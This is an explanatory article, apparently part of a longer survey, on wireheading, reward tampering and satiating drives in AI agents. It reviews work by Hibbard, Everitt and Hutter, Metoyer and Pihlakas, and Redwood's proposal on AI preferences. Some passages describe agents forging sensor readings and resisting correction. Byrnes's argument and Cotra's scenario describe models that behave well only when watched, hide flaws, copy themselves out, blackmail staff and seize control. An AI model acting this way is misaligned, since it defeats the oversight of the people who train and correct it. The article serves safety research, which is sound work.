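Suppose the house robot has drive strengths of 0.8 for charge and 0.6 for tidiness, and η is 0.1. A unit of charge earns a reward of 0.8. After one unit the strengths are about 0.76 and 0.64, and after three they are about 0.68 and 0.73, so the robot earns more by switching to tidying. The reward at each step is still a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the robot's recent history.

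Kompella and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the agent keeps switching between its drives. In a maze of three rooms, each with a different source of reward, the agent collected nearly equal amounts from all three after about 1,000 steps of exploration. They also added curiosity as a drive. Their method requires a model of how actions move the agent through the world, and they supplied that model.

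Because the arrow never gets shorter, the agent can never satisfy all its drives at once. It tires of one source only relative to the others, so an agent able to forge all its signals could keep switching between them forever.

### Training with concave utilities

Pihlakas, a co-author of the SFELLA benchmark, has since set out a research programme for training agents with concave utilities, where each extra unit adds less than the last. He keeps his squared penalties for needs that have a set point and adds logarithmic gains for resources that are useful without limit, such as money. A battery 4 units short of its set point incurs a penalty of 16, which outweighs the gain of about 13.8 from a million units of money, so the robot charges first without needing a strict order of priorities.

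He lists several ways this could fail. Someone could control the agent by pushing one of its readings far from the set point. Agents without limits might gain power over those that have them. Steep penalties for running short of a resource could also outweigh everything else. If the agent applied SFELLA's exponential penalty to money, for example, the penalty for a debt of 10 units would be about 22,000, far more than the penalty for the flat battery.

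The programme has produced few positive results so far. The SFELLA experiments used small grid worlds with two or three objectives. Standard learning algorithms and language models have done poorly on newer tests of homeostasis and balance. Pihlakas reports that training agents to imitate good behaviour has not yet been enough to solve these tests.

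## Tying a drive to the world instead of its signal

The rules for combining drives all work on readings, so a robot that can fake every reading may still gain by doing so whenever honest work would earn less than the best score. Some designs avoid this by having the robot score each plan on what it predicts the plan would do to the rooms, instead of on the reading it expects to receive.

Suppose no room in the house is tidy, and the robot can either force T to 100 or tidy all day. Tidying scores 80 whether the robot goes by the reading or by the rooms. Forcing T scores 100 by the reading but 0 by the rooms, which stay untidy. So a robot that goes by the reading forges it, and one that goes by the rooms tidies. This is still true if the drive has a set point. If the set point is 90 and tidying reaches only 80, a robot that goes by the reading does best by forging a reading of exactly 90.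 A robot that goes by the rooms gains nothing from the forgery, because the rooms are as far from the set point as before.

The second rule requires a model of the world that represents the rooms separately from the reading. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) notes that many practical agents have no explicit model. These agents learn only how much reward to expect from each action, so they make no predictions about the rooms that the designers could score.

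### Learning a model and then scoring it

Bill Hibbard proposed a rule of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He noticed that people often care about things they can't currently see. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and their happiness mattered to him. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs, because he would know the film was make-believe.

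Hibbard's agent works in two stages. It first learns a model of its environment by looking for the program q that best explains h, the history of its actions and observations. The best program is the one with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q),

so if two programs explain the history equally well, the agent prefers the shorter one. The agent then uses the model to work out how likely each hidden state z is, and averages over them:

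u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

If the house robot is 90% sure that the kitchen is tidy, for example, the kitchen adds 0.9 of a tidy room to its score. Taping a photograph over the lens adds nothing, because a good model predicts that the image will then be the same whatever state the rooms are in. This works only if the robot remembers the tape. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that any utility function based on a learned model must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model does.

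In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent observes a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 at each step if its guess from the step before matches the switch's actual setting. It can also replace its view of the switch with any value. With a clear view, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With a false view, it is right half the time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. An agent that scored 1 for matching its view of the switch would replace that view, since it could make the view match every guess.

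The agent protects its view because the switch keeps changing in ways it can't predict. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on further observations, so it would have no reason to keep its lens clear or to cover it. His results are examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents, and no known algorithm finds the best model in general.

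#### Finding the goal inside the model

The designers have to define the agent's goal before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. Hibbard suggests that they write a description, which could include text and pictures, and that software later match it to something in the model. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Until the model is accurate enough, a separate training goal makes the agent explore.

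The description may match nothing or several things. If the robot's designers use pictures to describe a tidy room, the description could fit a photograph of a tidy room as well as a real one. The robot would then have a reason to put up photographs, even though it scores its model rather than its reading. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, but he leaves the matching method to other research.

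Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of Hibbard's idea in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. They warn that further training can change how the agent encodes a belief. One model might represent 90% confidence that a room is tidy as (0.9, 0.1), and a later one as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then start to reward mess. The agent's beliefs also have to include whatever the task depends on. A model trained to predict camera images need not keep track of dust under the sofa if no image ever shows it.

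### Treating reward as evidence

Writing a utility function is harder than rewarding an agent when it does well. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep the convenience of a reward signal without giving the agent a reason to forge it. A judge rewards each state of the world according to the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The agent sees only its sensor's reading, which may differ from the judge's reward if the agent has tampered with the sensor. It uses the reading as evidence about which states the judge values, and tries to bring those states about.

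This change alone makes no difference. If the reading is 1, the agent keeps only those utility functions that give the current state a value of 1, so the state's expected utility is also 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward.

They illustrate this with a chess agent that can either lose or reach a neutral position worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the judge values a loss at −1 and a 1/3 chance that the judge values it at +1. It can manufacture evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy by losing on purpose and fixing its sensor at 1. It would treat that reading as proof that the judge likes losses, so it expects a utility of 1 from this plan.

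#### The constraint on beliefs

Everitt and Hutter prevent wireheading by comparing two of the agent's beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing the reading r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability it assigns to s really being worth r, given its uncertainty about the judge. The agent may take an action only if B and C are equal for every reading in every state the action could lead to.

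| Action | Chance of reading 1 (B) | Chance that the state is worth 1 (C) | Allowed? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose and fix the sensor at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |
| Lose with an honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Reach a neutral position honestly | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The neutral position is the best of the allowed actions. The designers don't have to list the ways to tamper, because the test uses only the agent's own probabilities.

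The theorem follows from Bayes' rule. After a reading r, the agent's new probability for a utility function u is

C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).

To find what the agent expects to believe after acting, we multiply this by B(r | s) and add up over all readings. When B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel and the sum is C(u), the probability that the agent started with. So the agent can't expect an allowed action to shift its beliefs towards an easier goal, although the reading it actually gets can still teach it something. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing milk does. The value of an allowed action becomes

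V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

which no longer contains the reading.

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a simulation with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions. The sensor could show the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always show −3 or always show 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor showed 3. The constrained agent could choose only allowed actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. This confirms that the mathematics works in a simple case, but the agent could move to any state and didn't have to learn how its sensor worked.

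#### What the constraint depends on

The theorem assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate. To meet this condition, Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate, and working out which initial beliefs about the judge would produce the readings that the agent expects there. Two well-chosen states were enough in a simulation with only ten possible utility functions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works if B and C agree only approximately. Small errors could also cause a strict test to bar actions that keep the sensor accurate. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it doesn't yet apply to a robot that works all day.

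The agent could also learn a goal that refers to the sensor. One candidate utility function assigns each state the value that the sensor shows, so no reading can be evidence against it. Suppose the house robot gives this candidate a probability of 0.85 and gives real tidiness 0.15. If it scores plans by this mixture, forging a reading of 100 in a filthy house scores 85, while honest work scores 80. The constraint would bar the forgery, because B gives a reading of 100 a probability of 1 and C gives it only 0.85. But if the robot became certain that only the reading mattered, B and C would agree and the constraint would allow the forgery. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such candidates may start with too little probability to matter, and propose limiting the agent to utility functions that ignore the state of the sensor.

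### Judging the future by the present reward function

A robot that can rewrite its reward function has a further way to tamper. Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy that they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs able to rewrite all their own code. An ordinary agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in place at that time. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores every future state with the function it has now. If θₜ is the reward function at step t and the agent is choosing at step k, the difference is between

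- ordinary agent: the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future steps
- current-function agent: the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ) over future steps.

At each step, the agent predicts the states that each policy would lead to, scores them with its current function, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring policy. The house robot would gain nothing by replacing this function with one that always returns 100, because the current function would still give the dirty rooms 0.

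In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, the reward settings start at +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. An ordinary agent changes the settings so that it gains from collecting everything, for example two rocks and a diamond. Under the original settings, that collection is worth 2 − 1 = 1, while the two rocks alone are worth 2. The current-function agent judges plans by the original settings, so it leaves them unchanged and plans to collect only rocks.

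#### Whether the agent accepts correction

The designers want the user to correct this agent so that it collects diamonds. Whether the agent allows this depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it predicts that, once corrected, it will collect the diamond and leave the rocks, it scores that future as −1 by its present utility function. It therefore avoids the user and keeps its faulty goal, by the same reasoning that stops it from corrupting its goal. Hibbard similarly proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function.

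Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it will always follow its present function. It predicts that meeting the user won't change its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting. After the user corrects it, it plans with the new function and collects diamonds as intended. Some analyses suggest that Q-learning, a common algorithm, may naturally produce agents of this kind, and that some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, may produce agents that resist correction.

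This way of planning could also help with changing a set point. If the robot's tidiness target is 50% and its owners are about to raise it to 90%, the robot still judges the future by the 50% target. It expects neither a loss when its drive jumps nor a gain from reducing the drive afterwards, so it has no reason to prevent the change or encourage it. But it also has no reason to protect its target from accidents or to prepare for a new one, and might throw away cleaning supplies that it would need the next day.

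Everitt and colleagues consider two designs that do plan for corrections:

- The agent can treat feedback as evidence of what its users want. It then has a reason to seek feedback, but it might interrogate them to get more, or ignore a good correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.
- It can pursue the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. It then can't choose its own target by manipulating users, but it may ignore a correction that they would not have made in the imagined case.

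Either design could use its current learning process to judge the future, just as the simpler agent uses its current function. If the learning went wrong, the users could then switch it off without the agent resisting.

#### Remaining ways to tamper

The argument that the agent won't tamper with its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The argument also assumes that the function scores the state of the world and not the function itself. Otherwise, the agent could prefer one setting of the function for its own sake.

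Even if these assumptions hold, the agent can still corrupt the function's input. If the present function scores camera images, the agent can score 100 in the future by putting a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the design with rewards based on the agent's beliefs, which under their assumptions removes the incentive to tamper with either the function or its input. The combination doesn't fix a poor definition of tidiness, so the robot could still sweep everything into the wardrobe. They say the principles still need to be turned into practical algorithms and tested where tampering is possible.

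### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

A robot that judges plans by what it values will do well only if training has given it the right values. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that most reward functions can't give a highly capable agent the right values. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, so even a perfectly accurate reward for tidy rooms is behaviorist. Other rewards also depend on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity does, because whether something is new depends on what the agent already knows. Byrnes believes that human drives for morality and social approval work similarly, with the brain crudely reading its own thoughts to calculate reward.

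He objects to behaviorist rewards because a penalty for lying works in practice as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose hiding rubbish saves the house robot effort worth 1, and its owners deduct 5 if they notice. When they are home, they notice 90% of the time, so hiding rubbish earns 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 on average. When they are out, they notice 10% of the time, so it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Training then favours hiding rubbish when nobody is home.

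Byrnes expects a capable agent to extend this lesson to much more serious behaviour. It might cooperate in the laboratory while hoping to secretly copy itself to the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. The copy would help with almost any goal. If the agent wanted to wirehead, for instance, the copy could blackmail the staff into setting the agent's reward to the maximum.

One possible defence is to set traps and punish the agent when it falls for them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times learns which escape attempts fail, but still wants to escape and will leave if a riot opens the gates. Existing programs also learn rules with exceptions, for example that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue, so we may not be able to count on an agent learning "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the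 rules unless nobody will notice".

Readers raised stronger objections in the comments on Byrnes's post. One argued that each reward covers actions over a limited period, so training shouldn't encourage power-seeking that pays off much later. Byrnes answered that people make plans far longer than their experience, such as his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. The same reader argued that overseers needn't be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes replied that he was predicting what the agent would want, not whether it would get the chance to act on it. This makes his claim easier to defend but less alarming, because good oversight could still prevent the harm.

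Byrnes also accepts that his basic argument isn't conclusive, since training doesn't always find the strategy that earns the most reward. He is mainly concerned with future systems that learn and plan like a human brain. He considers language models less exposed to the problem as long as most of their ability comes from imitating text, but thinks their exposure grows as reinforcement learning contributes more.

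Another reader asked why an agent couldn't also fake the internal signs of sincerity to cheat a reward that depends on its thoughts. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his argument applies to at least some such rewards, including curiosity, and that he had not yet explained how others would avoid it. Hibbard's approach has a similar problem when a reward function depends on the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may gain by entering a belief state that the function decodes incorrectly, so the designers need a reliable way to read the agent's beliefs as well as its sensors.

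## Testing whether a satiating agent still stimulates itself

If an agent has no world model that its designers can interpret, they have to base its reward on its sensor readings, which it may be able to change. If its drive has a set point, the most it can gain by changing them is the amount of drive it started with. But this limit doesn't guarantee that training will produce an agent that does its work.

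In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University gave agents a bounded drive and an action that satisfied it instantly. Nearly all of these agents failed to learn tasks that most agents learned when the action was missing.

### Three needs and a reset action

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The faster it finishes, the closer its task reward is to 1. Finishing DoorKey in 20 steps earns about 0.97.

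The agent also needs to explore, grasp objects and open doors. Each need is a number from 0 (satisfied) to 1, which starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view of the grid lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking up an object sets the need to grasp to 0, and opening a door sets the need to open doors to 0. The agent's drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the agent earns reward when its drive falls and loses reward when it rises. If we ignore growth, picking up the key earns 0.5² = 0.25 and the first new view earns 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09.

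MiniGrid agents have seven actions, one of which does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to 0. An agent that uses it on its first step earns 0.75 without exploring, grasping or opening anything. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it has tampered with the input of its reward function.

Each run trained an agent with PPO for two million steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. A run counted as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training. Metoyer tried two growth rates, at which a need takes 160 or 40 steps to rise from 0 to 1. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Some runs also used advantage normalization, which rescales these estimates so that every small batch has the same average and spread.

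| Task | Growth per step | Normalization | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, all runs | | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Unlike Olds's rats, which pressed as fast as they could, Metoyer's agents with a reset pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and 19% to 27% at the faster rate. An agent that chose its actions at random would press it on about 14% of steps. The agents' other actions were close to random too. In DoorKey they got the key in at least 73% of episodes but got through the door in no more than 17%, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit.

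The trained DoorKey agents still kept their needs low. When Metoyer replayed them on 200 layouts, their average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from relief. PPO fails to learn the task, but the agent presses often enough to keep its needs low, so Metoyer avoids saying that PPO learns to tamper.

### Why the incentive does not explain the failure

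An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75, however it uses the reset. To find out how much an agent could earn by finishing, Metoyer had a program search for the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task, then replayed these routes with the needs switched on. The best routes used the reset once or twice and still finished the task. At the growth rates in the table, they earned at least 1.46 on every layout after discounting, more than twice the roughly 0.7 that the trained DoorKey agents earned.

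Repeated pressing yields little reward because the needs have to grow back first. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, then twenty steps after a reset each need is at 0.125 and the drive is at about 0.047. Another press gives a reward of about 0.047, but the agent has already lost that much while its needs grew. Metoyer calculated the best possible policy exactly for a simplified DoorKey grid with two needs. An available reset raised that policy's return by only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

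In MiniGrid, a better learner would press once or twice and then fetch the key, so an improved training method might fix the problem without any change to the reward. In the case that Africa and Ting analysed, by contrast, tampering gives the maximum reward at every step, and a better learner tampers more.

Metoyer made the comparison after finishing the experiments. It assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch of squares. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because agents trained without the reset had the same limited view and, at the slower growth rate, typically solved DoorKey in about 20 steps. The agents with a reset could have followed the same policy and ignored the extra action.

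### A possible explanation

Metoyer proposes an explanation for the failure but did not test it. A random agent presses the reset about once every seven steps. With growth of 1/160, the drive rises to only about 0.006 in that time, so the agent already gets nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything. It then has little left to learn from the reward except when to press. The logs are consistent with this explanation. With normalization on and the slower growth rate, the agent was pressing on 25% of steps after 200,000 steps of training and later settled at 6%.

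Normalization may then make the goal harder to learn. Every press yields a reward immediately, but a near-random agent rarely reaches the goal. If frequent small rewards set the scale of each batch, an occasional success may have too little influence on the policy. Metoyer couldn't separate this effect from others, because agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey when normalization was off.

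Half of the 80 DoorKey runs with a reset reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, and only one never reached it. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal but still ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. The reset therefore seems to have prevented learning in most runs, so there was little learned behavior for it to displace.

PPO's settings could also be responsible. The algorithm gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its policy random, so that it keeps exploring. When relief is already close to its limit, this bonus might be enough to stop an agent from settling on any plan. Metoyer used the same bonus throughout and says it is the setting that most needs testing.

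### Charging for each press

In DoorKey, with the slower growth rate and normalization on, Metoyer subtracted a price from the agent's reward each time it used the reset.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Average success over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 82% |
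| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 0% | 90% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.27 in exchange for relief worth up to 0.75. With a penalty of 0.1, the same number of presses would have brought the total to 2.7. This may be why the result changed so sharply between the two penalties, though Metoyer tested nothing in between. In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, which is between the two.

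With a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the task in all 20 runs, but they took longer than they did without the reset, and in 7 runs they still pressed at least once per episode.

The simulation detected every press, and the agent could not avoid the penalty. A house robot's designers could penalize it for covering the camera only if another sensor detected this, and the robot might be able to tamper with that sensor too. If the designers can detect tampering reliably, it may be simpler to block it than to penalize it.

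### Whether the drive was worth having

With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the drive at the slower growth rate raised this to 20 of 20 when the agent had no reset, but lowered it to 1 of 20 when the agent had a reset and could satisfy the drive itself. In KeyCorridor, agents solved all 20 runs without a drive and none with the drive and a reset.

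Satiation also contributed little to the drive's benefit. Metoyer found that agents with needs that never grew back solved DoorKey slightly sooner than agents with needs that did, in a median of about 283,000 steps compared with 312,000. Agents rewarded once for each useful event, such as picking up the key, also solved all 20 runs. When Metoyer removed the rewards for the key and the door and kept only the need to explore, agents solved 11 of 20 runs at a very slow growth rate and none at 1/160. Agents given a standard bonus for new views solved 17.

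The bound did protect the agents from one kind of reward hacking. Metoyer gave some agents a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door movement, with no limit. In all 20 runs they learned to collect it over and over, making about 297 pick-ups per episode. Under the same training settings, with normalization off, none of the agents with satiating needs did this.

With normalization on, however, some agents with satiating needs kept dropping and picking up the key, even without a reset. None did so when needs grew at a rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. They gained nothing from the habit. Agents trained at a faster rate of 1/20 had an average discounted return of −0.94, because the habit relieved one need while the other two rose towards their maximum. In KeyCorridor, the behaviour appeared early in training and then faded.

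### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. Fourteen held up. The other nine did not:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining growth, discounting and the weight on the drive predicts how many agents farm a need by repeating an action | Lowering γ should have left at most 2 farmers in 10, but there were 7 |
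| Agents that get paid once per event don't farm | All 10 met the definition of farming, but replays showed them only prolonging episodes |
| Agents farm because the habit sets in before they find the goal | Starting agents near the goal left 10 farmers in 20, compared with 9 |
| More weight on the drive causes more farming, and normalization removes the effect | Without normalization, no agent farmed at any weight |
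| Needs that grow back speed up learning | They didn't |
| Normalization makes agents press the reset repeatedly | Every agent did so with or without it |
| Agents keep pressing at a price of 0.1 and fail the task | All 20 solved it; the forecast was 3 |
| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | No agent was still farming at the end of training |
| At least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and later failed had first partly learned the task | 7 of 77 had |

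The price experiment is the most important of these failures, because it makes the remedy look better than Metoyer expected. Reporting all nine makes the work more credible, but readers have to trust Metoyer's record of when the predictions were written.

The experiments covered two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. The reset was always within reach and took a single step, whereas a robot would first have to find a photograph and get to its camera. Because of a fault, the software also missed door events during training in the first episode of each of 16 parallel copies of the environment. Metoyer can't rule out that this affected learning, but the cap of 0.75 holds either way.

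### Drugs in Snake and the noisy television

Earlier experiments gave agents distractions whose rewards had no set point. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir added a "drug" to the video game Snake. The snake grows as it eats and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. An ordinary seed earned 20 points and added one square to the snake's length. The drug earned k times as many points but added u squares, which made the rest of the game harder.

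The experiment used Q-learning agents on an 8 × 8 grid in three settings, with 20 training runs for each. In the first setting, the drug did nothing. In the second, it was worth 1.5 seeds and added 4 squares to the snake's length. In the third, it was worth 6 seeds and added 8 squares. The snake started 4 squares long, which left 60 free squares. Growing to fill them by eating only seeds would earn 1,200 points, while eating only the stronger drug would earn 900. Agents whose drug did nothing scored clearly higher than the rest. The others ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

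Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that is sufficient for addiction:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀,

where n is the width of the grid and L₀ the snake's starting length. They describe the stronger drug as meeting this condition, but with γ = 0.9 the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. To meet it, one drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. The condition therefore doesn't explain their result. They suggest themselves that the agents may have settled on a mediocre policy and that more exploration could help, which makes the experiment look more like Metoyer's learning failure than a case of irresistible reward.

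Burda and colleagues tested whether a "noisy TV" would attract curious agents, which earn reward when they fail to predict what they will see. Metoyer regards this experiment as the closest parallel to the reset. The agents could change the channel on a television, and because they couldn't learn to predict the random pictures, the reward never ran out. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to earn the task reward.

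A set point for curiosity would limit the reward an agent could get from the television. But Metoyer's agents neglected their task for a reward that was already limited, so designers who add a set point would still need to check whether the agent ignores the television.

### Agents that miss the set point

Agents may also fail to satisfy a drive when there is nothing to tamper with. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tested this in grid worlds with a 5 × 5 walking area. In the simplest task, more food is always better. In the homeostatic tasks, the agent loses points when its level of food, or of food and drink, is too low or too high.

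Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, each with three types of neural network, and ran 100 trials of each combination, with about a million training steps per trial. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, had a single trial, in which it could learn only from the messages in its conversation. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

| Task | Random actions | Best trained combination | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
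|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with set points | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The handwritten rules show that an agent can do well in all three tasks. The best learning agents matched these rules when more food was always better, but did no better than random actions when food had a set point. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, with best scores of −72.91 for food and −169.57 for food and drink. The averages don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little.

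Despite these scores, some agents can learn to stay near a set point. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a simulated agent learned to keep two resources close to their set points of 1 and 2. Success probably depends on the learning method and the environment as well as the reward.

Results can also vary between runs of the same method. Pihlakas reports seeing one algorithm do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. A designer who trained a single agent would probably miss this failure.

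### Language models that overshoot

Moving around a grid adds difficulties unrelated to set points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave language models only numbers. At each step the model received the current levels and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts to consume. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, each did 10 trials of 100 steps on four tests.

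Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target despite random drift. With two quantities, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was consuming 325. The quantity finished almost 11,000 units above its target, although random drift never moved it by more than a few units at a time.

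In another test, the models could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two resources, each with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by taking 3 units of one and 7 of the other. From step 11 it took only the first resource, and it finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A hint to balance the two helped considerably, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still moved from an even split to a single resource within six steps.

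In the fourth test, the models harvested food that grew back. One model took too much, which slowed regrowth, and the other took less than it could have.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers, fall back on maximising a single quantity, or become erratic during long, repetitive tasks. Copying seems the simplest explanation for a run of 15, 20 and 25. Reward-seeking fits poorly, because the reward reported to the models fell as they moved further from the target. These failures are therefore weak evidence about wireheading, but they show that stating a target and reporting the right reward may not keep a model near the target.

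The paper gives examples of failed trials without saying how many trials failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend the use of individual logs in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same project. They argue that models fail at different steps, and that if a model neglects resource A in one trial and resource B in another, the average looks balanced. That is a good reason to publish logs, but a count of failed trials would also avoid this problem. Without that count, it's hard to compare these models with newer, more capable ones.

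### Testing a new drive

The house robot's designers can borrow methods from these experiments before they rely on a satiating drive. They should use a simulation small enough for a program to find the best policy.

1. **Offer the shortcut.** Give the simulated robot an action that puts both stored readings at their set points and leaves the battery and the rooms unchanged. Making it available from the start gives the robot every chance to use it.

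2. **Train with and without it.** The designers should also train robots that have no drive, to find out whether the drive helps at all, and measure what a robot acting at random would earn. They need plenty of runs. If 5% of trained robots fail, 20 runs have about a 36% chance of including no failure, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

3. **Compare the result with the best policy.** If the best policy does the work but the trained robot doesn't, the designers should look at the training method. If the best policy forges the readings and neglects the work, better training would only make forgery more likely, and they have to change the reward or block the shortcut. The house robot that started with a drive of 17 is an example, because forging both readings at once earns it more than the 15.3 or so that honest work brings after discounting. In MiniGrid, finishing was the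 better choice because the task brought a separate reward that the reset couldn't supply.

4. **Vary the price.** The designers can raise the penalty for using the shortcut until the robot does its work in every run, then check whether they could impose that penalty in a real house. If the robot needs to expect a penalty of 2 and the designers can detect only half of its forgeries, they have to charge 4 for each one they detect.

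## Satisfying the reward-related wants of language models

The house robot's designers write its drives and can change them before training it, but nobody writes a language model's drives. Training may give the model wants that its developers never intended, such as a wish for high scores, which Højmark and colleagues found signs of in o3. Developers usually try to remove such wants with more training. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen proposes that developers instead satisfy those that take few resources to satisfy, as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control.

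Mallen compares these wants to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

He also considers a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more obedient while the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog is doing, but less obedient when the dog is out of sight or has found spilled food. Developers have a similar problem when a model does research they can't check, because it may get a high score for work that only looks good.

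Punishment can make this worse. In a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, developers catch a model called Alex hiding flaws in its work and train it to stop, but the training favours versions of Alex that hide flaws more carefully. Eventually the developers see no misbehaviour, and Alex seizes control once it is confident it will succeed. In Mallen's version, Alex has little to gain from deceiving the developers, because it gets a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining them, and good work adds only a small bonus.

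### Which wants are cheap

If a model wants a grader to give it a high score, developers can arrange that at almost no expense. If it wants training to reinforce its behaviour, they have to calculate an update to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Doing this for every output would raise running costs by about 70%. They could then discard the updated weights, provided the model doesn't care whether anyone uses them.

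Some wants sound similar but are hard or dangerous to satisfy:

- The model wants to influence the weights that developers actually deploy, especially for the company's most important work.
- It wants reward as a means to long-term power.
- It wants something that outsiders could affect from far away or in the future, so developers can't guarantee it.
- It wants to do harm, for example by disabling monitoring or hiding errors.

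Developers therefore need to know why a model wants a high score, which the belief-changing tests on o3 couldn't show.

### Finding the payment

Redwood Research suggests finding the right payment by offering the model real choices:

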